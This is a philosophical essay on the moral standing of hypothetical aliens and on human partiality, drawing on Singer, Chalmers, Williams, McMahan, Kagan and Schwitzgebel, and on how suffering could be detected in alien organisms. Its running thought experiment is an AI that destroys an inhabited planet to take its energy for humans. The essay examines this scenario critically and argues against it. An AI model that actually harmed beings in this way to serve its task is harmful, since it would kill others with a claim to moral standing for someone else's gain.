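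Singer holds that pain of the same intensity and duration is equally bad, whatever the species or planet of the being that feels it. An hour of agony for a B alien would count as much as an hour of equal agony for a physicist. He applies the same rule to pleasure. If we have reasonable grounds to think a creature may be able to suffer, he would give it the benefit of the doubt, with a discount for the uncertainty. What would count as reasonable grounds in an unfamiliar biology is a separate problem. Singer's rule gives B and C aliens moral standing whether or not they could join a society or keep a promise.

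The D aliens are the hard case because two of Singer's statements conflict over them. Chalmers quotes Singer's earlier book *Animal Liberation*, which calls the capacity to suffer and enjoy things a prerequisite for having any interests. By that standard, a D alien has no interests to act against. But near the end of the Nautilus essay, Singer writes that the existence of "another center of consciousness" places moral demands on us, and this includes D aliens because they are conscious.

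Chalmers tests whether moral standing requires pleasure or pain by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* species. They perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help the people around them, because they judge these things important. They are, in effect, the conscious D aliens.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. If forced to choose between saving one ordinary human and saving five Vulcans, he would save the Vulcans. *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, by Smithies, quotes an earlier version in which the choice is between one human and a whole planet of Vulcans. Chalmers thinks it obvious that we should not kill the Vulcans in that case.

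Chalmers means these cases to show that a being can have moral standing, even as much as a human, without any capacity for pleasure or pain. The case of the hour's drive supports only the weaker claim that a Vulcan's life counts for something. Because the drive is such a small benefit, the case leaves open whether a large benefit could justify the killing. The choice between five Vulcans and one human shows only that a Vulcan counts for more than a fifth of a human, and the planet case shows less than that. The claim of rough equality rests on Chalmers's direct judgment that killing a Vulcan is about as serious as killing a human. The cases leave room for feelings to matter, and Chalmers allows that the joy or suffering in a human's future might tip the balance in a choice between one human and one Vulcan.

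For readers who do not share these intuitions, Chalmers also imagines people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous difference to their moral standing. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people with a wider one, a view Chalmers calls monstrous.

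Smithies finds the intuitions strong but doesn't trust them. He points out that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for one's own convenience, though a rainforest has no welfare of its own. It matters because it affects beings that do, and perhaps Vulcans matter in the same way. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else who has standing, and killing it still seems just about as bad. The case of the alien planet nearly meets that stipulation, since humans do not care about the aliens and would gain from their destruction. So if Smithies is right about standing, an AI that destroyed a D civilisation to save one person an hour's drive would wrong none of its inhabitants. He could still regret the loss, because he thinks consciousness and beauty may have a value that isn't good *for* anyone. On his view, the loss would be like the burning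 of the forgotten poet's poem, but most people would feel that something worse had happened.

His other main example is the Blob, a conscious alien that drifts along the ocean floor. When it sees something red, it may even think "That is red", but it doesn't care about anything, including its own survival. Smithies argues that nothing could make the Blob's life go better or worse for it, so consciousness alone doesn't give a being moral standing. Chalmers says he is unsure about the Blob.

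The Blob is a good reason to doubt that every kind of consciousness confers standing, but the D aliens, unlike the Blob, have projects and object to the AI's plans. Smithies therefore has to argue that nothing really matters to them either. He thinks that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, or displeasure at the thought of going without, and that only desires of this kind give a being reasons to act. He compares the Vulcans to an imaginary man described by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear the news or enjoy the music. The man acts on the urge, but it gives him no good reason to turn the radios on.

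Chalmers answers that a Vulcan scientist pursues science because she judges it important, whereas the man with the radios doesn't judge what he does important. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and attribute them to different systems in the brain. This makes it plausible that the D aliens could want things, but it doesn't settle whether wanting without any feeling is enough for something to matter to them. Still, a D alien that asks the AI to stop and explains why looks much more like someone to whom things matter than like a man with a compulsion. It seems reasonable to treat the conscious D aliens as having standing unless someone offers a better argument that they lack it.

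The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) takes a tentative position between the two, on which a Vulcan's life contains nothing good or bad in itself, but this emptiness might be bad for the Vulcan compared with the life it could have had. If so, we would have strong moral reasons to give Vulcans the capacity to feel, if we could. An AI that accepted this would regard a D civilisation as needing help, and the emptiness of its members' lives would not excuse taking their planet.

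### Aims without consciousness

Chalmers is much less confident about beings with no consciousness at all, which philosophers call zombies. He would save one conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies. Most philosophers seem to agree that moral significance requires some kind of consciousness. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd reports that few reject this view.

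Carlsmith is unusually open to the minority view. In an argument about AIs that may not be conscious, he imagines aliens who examine human brains, find that human introspection lacks some precise arrangement of functions present in their own, and conclude that humans are not "schmonscious". Humans might protest that they have families and plans, and that they very much want to live. The aliens could grant all of this and carry on, because they would regard the protests as the output of an empty machine. If we would want these aliens to hesitate, we should probably hesitate before dismissing the unconscious D aliens on similar grounds.

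The strength of this argument depends on what consciousness turns out to be. If it is one of many functional arrangements a mind could have, humans who require it for moral standing look like the aliens who require schmonsciousness. But if there is a real difference between having experiences and having none, humans can say that the aliens have picked the wrong property. Carlsmith doubts that our current concept of consciousness is clear enough for so much of morality to depend on it, and for now he would rather include too many beings than too few.

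His other argument is that tolerance, or respect for others' boundaries, lets agents with different aims live together whether or not they feel anything. The AI has no practical need to get along with the D aliens, because they are helpless. But Carlsmith suggests that the test is whether a being would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances, and the D aliens would have been excellent partners if they had been better armed. The researcher Carl Shulman also puts desires, preferences and interests ahead of consciousness when he discusses AI, according to *In which I curate and relate great takes from 80k*.

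This approach has to settle how much agency is enough for moral standing. A thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be warm, and a chess program acts as if it wanted to win. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who gives up sentience as the test must explain why people may eat apples but not babies, and own a laptop but not a slave. His best guess is some combination of agency, cognitive sophistication and suitability for cooperation, which he calls hand-waving. It is also uncertain where sentience begins, but there may be a fact about it, even if nobody knows it. Agency seems to come in degrees all the way down to the thermostat, so we might have to choose where to draw the line. The D aliens would be well above any sensible line. The B aliens would get some weight for wanting food and shelter, but perhaps not much if sophistication is what counts.

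Uncertainty about whether unconscious beings matter morally might alone be enough to protect the unconscious D aliens. Chalmers considers a choice between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of humanoid zombies. His intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would kill the chicken. He reasons that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, it is reasonable to save a thousand zombies over a chicken. At those odds, a billion unconscious D aliens would count as much as a million chickens.

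### Equal standing

A being can have moral standing but less of it than a human. Chalmers says a being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial status if it matters for its own sake to any extent. He is tentatively attracted to the view that any conscious being has partial status and that conscious thought brings full status. On this view, the C aliens and the conscious D aliens would have the same moral status as humans, while the B aliens would have less unless they turned out to think.

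Others reject the idea of ranks. For Kant, basic moral status has no degrees, so all beings that have it have it equally. Korsgaard thinks it makes no sense to rank even humans and animals. She argues that whatever is important is important *to* someone, and that there is no neutral point of view from which to rank the individuals to whom things are important.

If moral standing comes in ranks, humans might not be at the top. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, think that some alien civilisations are likely to be morally enhanced, meaning that they reason well about ethics and consistently act on their conclusions, which humans do not. If standing rises with moral ability, such aliens would outrank us, and an AI working for them could make the same case for dismantling Earth.

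### What killing takes away

If we owed the B aliens only freedom from suffering, an AI that killed every alien instantly and painlessly would do the B aliens no wrong. Many people believe something like this about farm animals. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, uses the name "Surprising Claim" for the view that we have strong reasons not to cause animals pain, but no strong reasons not to kill them in the prime of life. She considers four views that would make the claim true and rejects them all.

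The obvious reply to the claim is that death deprives its victim of the life it would otherwise have had. If a B alien has forty pleasant summers ahead of it, killing it takes them away, even though it never looked forward to them. The better those summers would have been, the more it loses.

This also explains how killing one being could be worse than killing another of equal standing. The philosopher McMahan sets out an account on which killing an animal is less wrong than killing a person because the animal loses less by dying. Pain makes little difference to the comparison, since both deaths may hurt equally. A C alien halfway through raising its children and writing a history of its city would lose more by dying than a B alien of the same age, although a day of equal pain would count the same for each. Whether equal pain counts equally is disputed. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan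 describes individuals whose psychology and status might plausibly make their suffering matter less than a person's, and asks whether most animals fall between these individuals and persons.

A D alien has no pleasure to lose, so if pleasure were the only good in life, death would not be bad for it. *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (McMahan 1992) examines a different account, on which death is bad because it frustrates desires. On this account, death could be bad for a D alien, which may have a half-finished proof and many other plans that death would defeat. But the account makes the deaths of the B aliens seem trivial, because they may want nothing beyond their next meal.

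It seems better to say that death can take either kind of good. On Korsgaard's simpler view, a creature's good is to function well as the kind of creature it is, which is essentially the same thing as its life. So a healthy B alien that has never made a plan loses its good when it dies. She thinks pleasure is an important part of an animal's good but not all of it, so the conscious D aliens could have a good of their own. The unconscious ones probably could not, since she thinks only beings with conscious selves have a good of this kind.

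| What gives standing | B: feels, cannot reason | C: feels and reasons | D: reasons, conscious, no pleasure or pain | D: reasons, not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational nature | No | Yes | Yes, if it can follow moral principles | Yes, if it can follow moral principles |
| Reason, social life and culture together | Partly, if it could join a society | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having a good of one's own | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
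| Pleasure and pain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consciousness of any kind | Yes, perhaps less than a human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agency and preferences | To some extent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

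## Whether loyalty to humanity justifies putting humans first

A defender of the AI can accept that the C aliens have the same moral standing as humans and still think that humans may put humans first. A mother may buy shoes for her own son before a stranger's son simply because he is hers, without thinking that he has higher moral standing. If humanity is something like a large family, perhaps people may favour it in the same way, and perhaps an AI may do so on their behalf.

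The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published after his death. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who criticises the essay, calls it the most sophisticated defence of the view.

### Williams's argument

Williams begins by rejecting the old idea that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things, whether as the best of God's creatures or as the most wretchedly fallen. He thinks that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe still half believe this. They suppose that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance, when there was never any such test. (He reports that Frank Ramsey was less impressed by the size of the universe than his friends were, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

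Humans can matter more to humans than other creatures do, even if there is no cosmic point of view from which they could matter more. Someone can send help to a human before a dog without believing that humans are more important in an absolute sense.

Critics such as Singer ask what justifies this preference. To them, "it's a human being" seems no better a reason than "he's white", so they call the preference speciesism. Williams replies that racists seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or moral character, which helped keep the system going. People who put humans first mostly don't appeal to such qualities. If they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking how rational those people are. For them, "it's a human being" seems to be a sufficient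 reason by itself.

Williams admits that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes, so he asks what the critics would put in its place. Singer bases the greater seriousness of killing humans on properties such as self-awareness and rationality, and would check each individual for them. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value humanity. If they count because the world is better for containing them, the critics are relying on the cosmic point of view again. Williams finds insects truly wonderful, and it isn't obvious that such a point of view would favour us over them.

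Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu's reply that racists could drop their rationalisations and treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau answers that Williams was describing how such prejudices have worked in practice, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. That is fair to Williams, but a racist who gave up bad arguments and kept the racism would be little better. So putting humans first can't be justified just because people offer no further reason for it. Williams's stronger argument is that his critics' own values have no firmer foundation.

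### The visitors

To show what loyalty to the species involves, Williams imagines intelligent visitors from space. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. Others are pleasant to look at and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence is destabilising, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

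Humans split into collaborators, who accept the visitors' reasons, and resisters, who organise under the banner "Defend humanity". To make the choice harder, Williams supposes that the visitors are fair-minded and far-sighted, know our history well, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He doesn't claim that they would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But a collaborator who relied on universal principles and still hesitated could not be sure the hesitation was more than self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

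Williams takes the resisters' banner to express loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have, and compares it to a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We rarely need to spell this idea out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to *its* species in reply. Williams doesn't think this justifies every act of loyalty. He notes that group loyalty often comes with lies about differences and "sheer violence", and says that some of these objections also apply to how we treat animals.

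### Humans as the visitors

On the alien planet, humans, or at least their AI, are the visitors. The C aliens can organise their own resistance in the name of their species. If there is no cosmic point of view, nothing makes their loyalty worse than ours, and anyone who admires the human resisters in Williams's story ought to admire the alien ones.

This symmetry doesn't by itself oblige humans to leave. Two football supporters can each recognise that the other's loyalty is as good as their own and still cheer for opposite teams. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that the tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. Williams uses the remark to explain why people whom visitors proposed to eat would be crazy to stop and debate the visitors' rights. The remark would excuse the AI as well as the aliens if taken literally,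 but Williams applies it to those under attack. On the alien planet humans are the attackers, and unlike a tiger they can understand a request to justify themselves.

Humans also have a worse motive than Williams's visitors, because humans want the energy, while the visitors would remove us to make the universe better. This makes humans more like the invaders in the film *Independence Day*. Williams calls the film puerile because it makes the ethics so easy, since the invaders want to destroy us and we defend ourselves. His story about the visitors supports the loyalty of those facing destruction, but getting from a right to resist invaders to a right to invade would take another argument, which Williams doesn't offer.

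Much of what Williams says counts against the invasion. He thinks we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals "so far as they are in our power", and he notes that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion for them. The AI has put every creature on the planet in human power, including the B aliens. Williams also says that when creatures can answer back, anyone who thinks the only question is how *we* should treat *them* has seriously underestimated the problem, ethically as well as prudentially. If two species are too different to share a life, he suggests a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance. The C and D aliens already live at a distance, so humans could keep such a pact by doing nothing.

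But on Williams's view, the aliens' protection depends on what humans can be brought to care about. Elsewhere he argues that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that these motives include loyalties and patterns of emotion as well as desires, and that deliberation can involve imagination, so people can have a reason to care about something they don't care about now.

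The indifferent humans in our case probably have such a reason, since most of them already hate cruelty and can imagine being invaded. But if no sound reasoning could bring some humans to care, Williams would have to say that they had no reason to spare the aliens. A moral realist would object to this as much as to Yudkowsky's account of "right".

### Whether the loyalty is a prejudice

In a passage that Grau quotes, Singer says that when asked which side he is on, the right and courageous thing is to reject the tribal instinct and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever see no alternative to removing our species, but he would accept removal if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

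Citizens whose country starts an unjust war can say the same, and most people would think better of them for it. Singer's answer therefore removes loyalty as an excuse for destroying the aliens. But it doesn't guarantee their safety, because he judges acts by their consequences for everyone affected and would presumably ask the aliens to accept the same verdict he would accept for us.

Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary because it is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species can't be what matters to us. Grau replies that "human being", as people use it in moral life, is not a biological term. We would still think of our silicon neighbours as human in the ordinary sense, so the example doesn't show that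 being human is unimportant.

*McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau, 2015) draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observes that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or suffer, so a theory based only on an individual's capacities can't easily explain why we don't. In a passage the paper quotes, Diamond says that a person who never has the use of reason still has a human life to lead, and that this life contains a terrible deprivation. A dog with the same abilities has lost nothing and may have a very good life for a dog.

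These examples give us good reason to think that being human matters to how we bury, pity and care for one another, but they don't justify digging up a planet that belongs to someone else. Grau would probably agree, since he finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a status equal to a human's or higher. He claims only that being human can count morally, and doesn't try to say when or by how much.

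Savulescu does think that self-interest could justify humans in resisting the visitors. He says that morality and self-interest are separate sources of reasons, so a soldier whose duty is to die for his country might still have most reason to desert. Grau complains that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could defend resistance *morally*. Savulescu's answer is even less useful to someone defending the AI. It might explain why desperate people would take the aliens' energy, as it explains why a soldier would desert, even though what they did was wrong.

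The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that putting humans first is a prejudice. He counts a belief as a prejudice if people hold it on evidence that they wouldn't accept for other beliefs of the same kind, as racists do with their claims about intelligence. Someone who has a strong intuition that human interests count for more, and who trusts moral intuitions on other subjects too, isn't prejudiced by this standard.

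*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reports that many philosophers found Kagan's argument unsatisfactory, but reaches his conclusion by a different argument. It argues that because equally able, well-informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, neither side can reasonably call the other prejudiced. The paper explicitly does not claim that speciesism is true. An honest and careful person can still be wrong about whom one may kill, and their honesty would not make the killing less harmful to the victims.

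Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Practical Ethics report of one of his lectures, he pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. A reader objected that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like us, so citing him is like a white person citing a friend with a tan as proof of not being racist. The creature that looks like wet gravel is perhaps a better test than Superman.

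Kagan himself holds that persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, count for more than other beings. So do "modal persons", who could have been persons but cannot now become so, such as a human whose brain failed to develop normally. Kagan suggests this explains why a severely impaired human might count for more than an animal with similar abilities. His view does not support killing the C aliens, who are already persons. The B aliens would count for less than humans because they are not persons and never could have been, not because of their species.

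Even that ranking is hard to defend. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that if it matters that a being could have been a person, it should matter at least as much that it could still become one. He imagines a gene sequence that would slowly turn a dog into a person. With such a treatment, dogs would be potential persons, and the theory would no longer identify anything special about humans. An AI that can dismantle a planet could perhaps also turn a B alien into a person.

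The Practical Ethics post agrees with Singer that equal pain counts equally, and says it is no more reasonable to give suffering extra weight because it is a person's than because it is a man's. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued both Singer's argument and the principle of equal consideration that Singer offers in place of speciesism.

### Special relations

McMahan comes closest to explaining what loyalty can justify. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he accepts that some relations give people moral reasons. A father, for example, has a special reason to feed his daughter that a passer-by doesn't have. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-relative* because they apply only to people in the relation. But McMahan thinks our basic reasons not to kill or harm others come from what those others are like in themselves, and these reasons potentially apply to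 everyone.

He also doubts that belonging to the same species is much of a relation. He thinks it is more like belonging to the same race, since it is not close or personal like parenthood, or made up of shared values like membership of a culture. In an earlier book, *The Ethics of Killing*, he couldn't quite rule out that it matters, but he thought it could matter only minimally. He also thought that being human adds little to anyone's sense of identity, because it doesn't significantly set us apart from anything else. Grau answers that people do feel the force of "But we are all human beings!" when they argue against nationalism.

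Meeting the C aliens would probably settle this disagreement in Grau's favour, because being human would for the first time set us apart from other beings who could notice the difference. But McMahan, in *The ethics of killing*, compares loyalty to the species with nationalism, which leads members of a nation to do a great deal for one another and often makes them less sensitive to outsiders. If meeting the aliens made humans proud of their species, they might treat an alien city as badly as proud nations have treated foreign ones.

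Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a better basis for the loyalty. Partiality, they argue, needs a relationship worth valuing. You may save your brother from drowning instead of two strangers, but sharing a race with someone would not justify the same choice. They suggest that humans have such a relationship in their shared history, during which they developed the abilities that separate them from other animals. They admit that this is only a sketch, and that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two philosophers whose accounts of partiality they draw on, are sceptical about extending it to humanity.

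### What loyalty permits

Suppose, though, that the sketch succeeds and humans may be partial to humans. What they may do then depends on whether they are rescuing, spending, taking or killing. We can compare each case with similar ones involving families and nations.

Pugh and colleagues imagine a burning building with a benevolent extraterrestrial in one room and a human in another, and time to save only one. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think you must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is an ordinary person, they find it at least plausible that you may save the human. Similarly, if the aliens' star were about to flare and the AI had one small ship, it could perhaps take the human explorers and leave a similar number of C aliens behind. A man may save his brother before two strangers, but few people would let him save his brother before a crowded ferry, so the permission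 presumably no longer holds when many more aliens than humans are at stake.

*Spending more on one's own.* Parents pay for piano lessons while other people's children go without medicine, and governments build hospitals mainly for their own citizens. Hardly anyone thinks a parent must spend equally on every child in the world, though many people think the rich should do much more for outsiders. An AI that put all its effort into human medicine and did nothing for sick aliens might be ungenerous, but it wouldn't have attacked anyone. Even in spending, though, it should probably favour humans only slightly. Pugh and colleagues think partiality matters only after we have met our stricter duties to non-human persons, and they quote McMahan's view that it could justify doing only "marginally more" for humans.

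*Taking what nobody owns.* A family that gathers driftwood from an empty beach wrongs nobody, even if a family further along the coast is colder. In the same way, the AI may take metal from a dead moon and send all of it to Earth. But it can't treat an inhabited planet as unowned. British colonists treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, although people had lived there for tens of thousands of years, and loyalty to Britain did not make this true. The C and D aliens would claim their planet if anyone asked them. The B aliens can't claim anything, but they depend on the planet as their habitat. Even taking metal from the dead moon might wrong the aliens if the moon raises the tides that bring them their food.

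*Killing outsiders.* A father may spend his savings on a kidney transplant for his daughter, and he may save her from drowning before he saves another child, but he may not kill a stranger for a kidney. Nor may a government bomb a neighbouring country's villages to reach the coal underneath, however cold its own citizens are. McMahan's account explains this limit. The stranger's claim not to be killed comes from the stranger's own characteristics, which the father's love for his daughter doesn't change. If even a parent's love can't justify the killing, loyalty to several billion people, most of whom one has never met, is very unlikely to. Whether an enormous benefit could outweigh the claim is a separate question about rights against being killed for others' gain, and it would arise even if the killer had no tie to those who benefited.

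The comparison with a stranger's kidney fits the C aliens and the conscious D aliens, who have a good claim to the same standing as the stranger. The B aliens are arguably more like deer, which people do kill to feed their families. But loyalty isn't what justifies this, since most people who think a man may shoot a deer to feed his own daughter also think he may shoot one to feed a stranger's daughter. They believe that deer have lower standing than humans. So anyone defending the killing of the B aliens has to argue about their standing, or about how much they suffer and lose.

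Loyalty is also hard to use as a defence of the AI because the AI isn't human. "She's one of us" is a reason for members of the group, so the AI can't give it as its own reason unless the ordinary idea of humanity that has room for silicon neighbours also has room for the AI. McMahan makes a related point about Martians, who would not share whatever special reason humans have to look after one another. The AI could still act as an agent for humans, as a nanny looks after the children in her care before other children. That may be enough to justify rescuing humans first or gathering metal for them. But employers can't give their agents a permission they don't have themselves. For example, a bodyguard may not shoot a passer-by because his employer wants the man's coat, since the employer may not shoot him for it either.

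## Whether alien organisms suffer and how much their suffering counts

The creatures in version B suffer by stipulation, but an AI arriving at their planet would have to find out whether they do. Suppose it sees grey mats, each about the size of a doormat, creeping over warm rocks. When a mat touches something too hot, it pulls back and avoids that spot for days. The mats have no faces or voices, and nothing inside them looks like a nerve.

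We usually judge whether an animal is in pain by analogy with ourselves. A dog that yelps and holds up a paw behaves much as we would, and it has a nervous system like ours. In his essay for Nautilus, Singer adds that shared ancestry strengthens the inference, because mechanisms inherited from the same ancestor probably work in similar ways. The inference gets weaker as the common ancestor gets older. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor about 600 million years ago. It was a worm-like creature that lived before there were any minds on Earth, so Singer concludes that minds have evolved here at least twice.

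But even an octopus has neurons, made from the same kinds of molecules as ours. The mats share no ancestor with us and have no neurons, so the AI can judge whether they suffer only from their behaviour and whatever it can learn about how they work inside.

### Damage, avoidance and pain

Detecting damage doesn't require feeling anything. A person who touches a hot stove starts pulling their hand away before it hurts, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord. A patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing, but their heart may still speed up when the surgeon cuts. Avoiding damage may not require feeling either, as when a bacterium swims away from acid. A creature can also suffer without acting on it, as when a grieving person sits still all afternoon.

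The AI could use a heater and a camera to quickly establish that the mats detect and avoid heat, but finding out whether the heat feels bad to them is much harder.

Biologists have a milder version of this problem with crabs and insects, and they look for behaviour that a simple reflex explains poorly. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to leave a kind of shell they liked less. A fixed reflex would have driven them out of either shell, so the crabs seem to have weighed escaping the shock against keeping a good home. Robyn Crook injected dilute acid into one arm of octopuses. They tended the spot with their beaks, later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection, and came to prefer a chamber where a local anaesthetic had given them relief. This combination of wound care and learning suggests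 that the octopuses wanted an unpleasant state to stop.

These markers don't prove that an organism suffers. The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, will cross a noxious barrier to reach food if it is hungry enough. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues doubted that this was a real trade-off, because one reflex might be suppressing another. A programmer could give a robot vacuum cleaner a similar rule based on its battery level. Several markers together are better evidence than one, especially when the animal copes with a situation its ancestors never met.

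The AI would also have to adapt these tests. A mat has no paw to guard, and if it took forty years to heal a burn, a week of filming would show no wound care. An anaesthetic from Earth might have no effect on the mat or might dissolve it. But the AI could search for a local substance that made injured mats stop protecting the burnt side without changing their other behaviour. If injured mats then made an effort to get the substance and healthy ones ignored it, that would be good evidence of something like pain relief, even if nobody understood the chemistry.

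Evolution provides another kind of evidence. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, and feeling might also have evolved wherever it was useful. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, mentions three of the theories about how feeling is useful. Good and bad feelings might carry information in a form that motivates action, let an animal compare unlike options, or help it learn. The mats must also choose between food and safety, so they might have evolved feelings too. But this shows only that something in a mat has to make that choice, and a D alien would make it without any pleasure or pain.

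### What the aliens are made of

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does. On their view, pain is roughly the state that damage causes and that takes over a creature's attention, makes it try to get away, and teaches it to stay away in future. If the AI found such a state in the mats, a functionalist would infer that they feel pain, whatever they are made of. The philosopher David Lewis imagined Martians who think by inflating hydraulic sacs, and functionalists can accept that these Martians would feel pain when pinched. Functionalists haven't settled how closely a creature's organisation must match ours for it to feel pain. The vacuum cleaner may be in pain if a rough match is enough, but perhaps even octopuses don't feel pain if every detail must match.

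Other philosophers and scientists think that consciousness depends on a particular kind of biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties it to properties of living matter, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith ties it to metabolism. People often cite these views as reasons to doubt that a computer could be conscious, but the mats are alive, so they may meet these biological requirements. Only a stricter view, on which consciousness needs something very like our neurons, would rule them out.

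In the best-known argument against the stricter view, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. You would go on saying that you felt fine, which is meant to show that a silicon brain can be conscious. The philosophers Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree with critics that the surgeon probably couldn't do this. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which are sensitive to different chemicals in different ways. Blood flow and nitric oxide drifting in through the membrane also affect what the neuron does, and probably only another neuron could respond to all of this in the same way. They add that you might say you felt fine even if your consciousness were fading.

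But they point out that this failure is evidence only about consciousness like ours. Other materials might support other kinds of consciousness, just as many materials can make music even though only wood and gut may make exactly the sound of an old violin. Even on Earth, molluscs often have nerve cells that send and receive signals through the same branches, whereas ours mostly use separate ones.

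They also describe how different alien chemistry could be. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, and chemists have found thousands of other sets that might work about as well. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon could serve some of the functions that oxygen and phosphorus serve on Earth. Life built on long chains of silicon is almost certainly impossible. The mats therefore probably contain carbon, but the AI can't infer from this whether they feel anything.

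### The Copernican argument

In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel considers aliens who build cities and fly spaceships, and asks why we would assume they are conscious. He doesn't think their sophisticated behaviour is enough to show this, because people keep their balance without thinking about it and computers win at chess without being conscious. He prefers an argument named after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

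*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) argues that, without evidence that humans are special, we should assume that we are not the only behaviourally sophisticated species that is conscious, or one of only a few. A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate on complex projects, whether or not it is conscious. The paper assumes that at least a thousand such species have existed or will exist in the observable universe, which is only about one for every billion galaxies. If humans alone were conscious, or humans and a few others, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe.

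This alone doesn't show that most such species are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of them were, but less so if 20% were. To argue that most are, they appeal to simplicity. If some sophisticated species have no experiences, there should be some important difference between them and the others, such as an inability to learn flexibly. Where we find no such difference, we should assume consciousness until we learn otherwise, for example by discovering that the aliens are solid wood inside.

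One objection is that everything is special in some respect, just as any five cards are an extremely unlikely hand if you describe them exactly. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush is still more striking than a random hand, and that being the only conscious species would be like the royal flush. Another objection is that we have no reason to compare ourselves with sophisticated species rather than with all things that contain carbon. We are certainly special in that larger group, which includes lumps of coal. They answer that the principle applies only where we have no evidence already, and we know about coal.

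A harder objection to answer is that only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, so even if one species in a thousand were conscious, everybody who ever felt lucky to be conscious would belong to that one. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest counting anything that behaves like an observer as an observer, which keeps the unconscious species in the comparison. A critic can reject this because an unconscious species has no experience of its situation. The appeal to luck is therefore weaker than it looks. That leaves the simpler idea that Schwitzgebel considers the core of the intuition, which is that we have no reason to think neurons are special among all the materials that could support such behaviour.

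The assumption also fails for mimics. A toy that says "hello" doesn't mean to greet anyone. Its maker copied the sound from people who do. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that large language models are mimics too, because they learn by matching human text, and that we can't infer consciousness from what they write. So when a C alien who has never met a human says that something hurts, its words are better evidence of pain than the same words from a chatbot. The AI would still need to check whether the alien is another kind of mimic, such as a predator that evolved to imitate the cries of its prey's young.

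The Copernican argument is a good reason to presume that the intelligent aliens are conscious, but a conscious being may not suffer. The D aliens are as sophisticated as the C aliens, so the argument applies equally to both. We could extend it by saying that we would also be oddly special if we were the only conscious species that ever felt bad. This extension seems about as plausible as the original, but it too is only a presumption, and the AI would have to give it up if it found that the D aliens never seek relief from anything.

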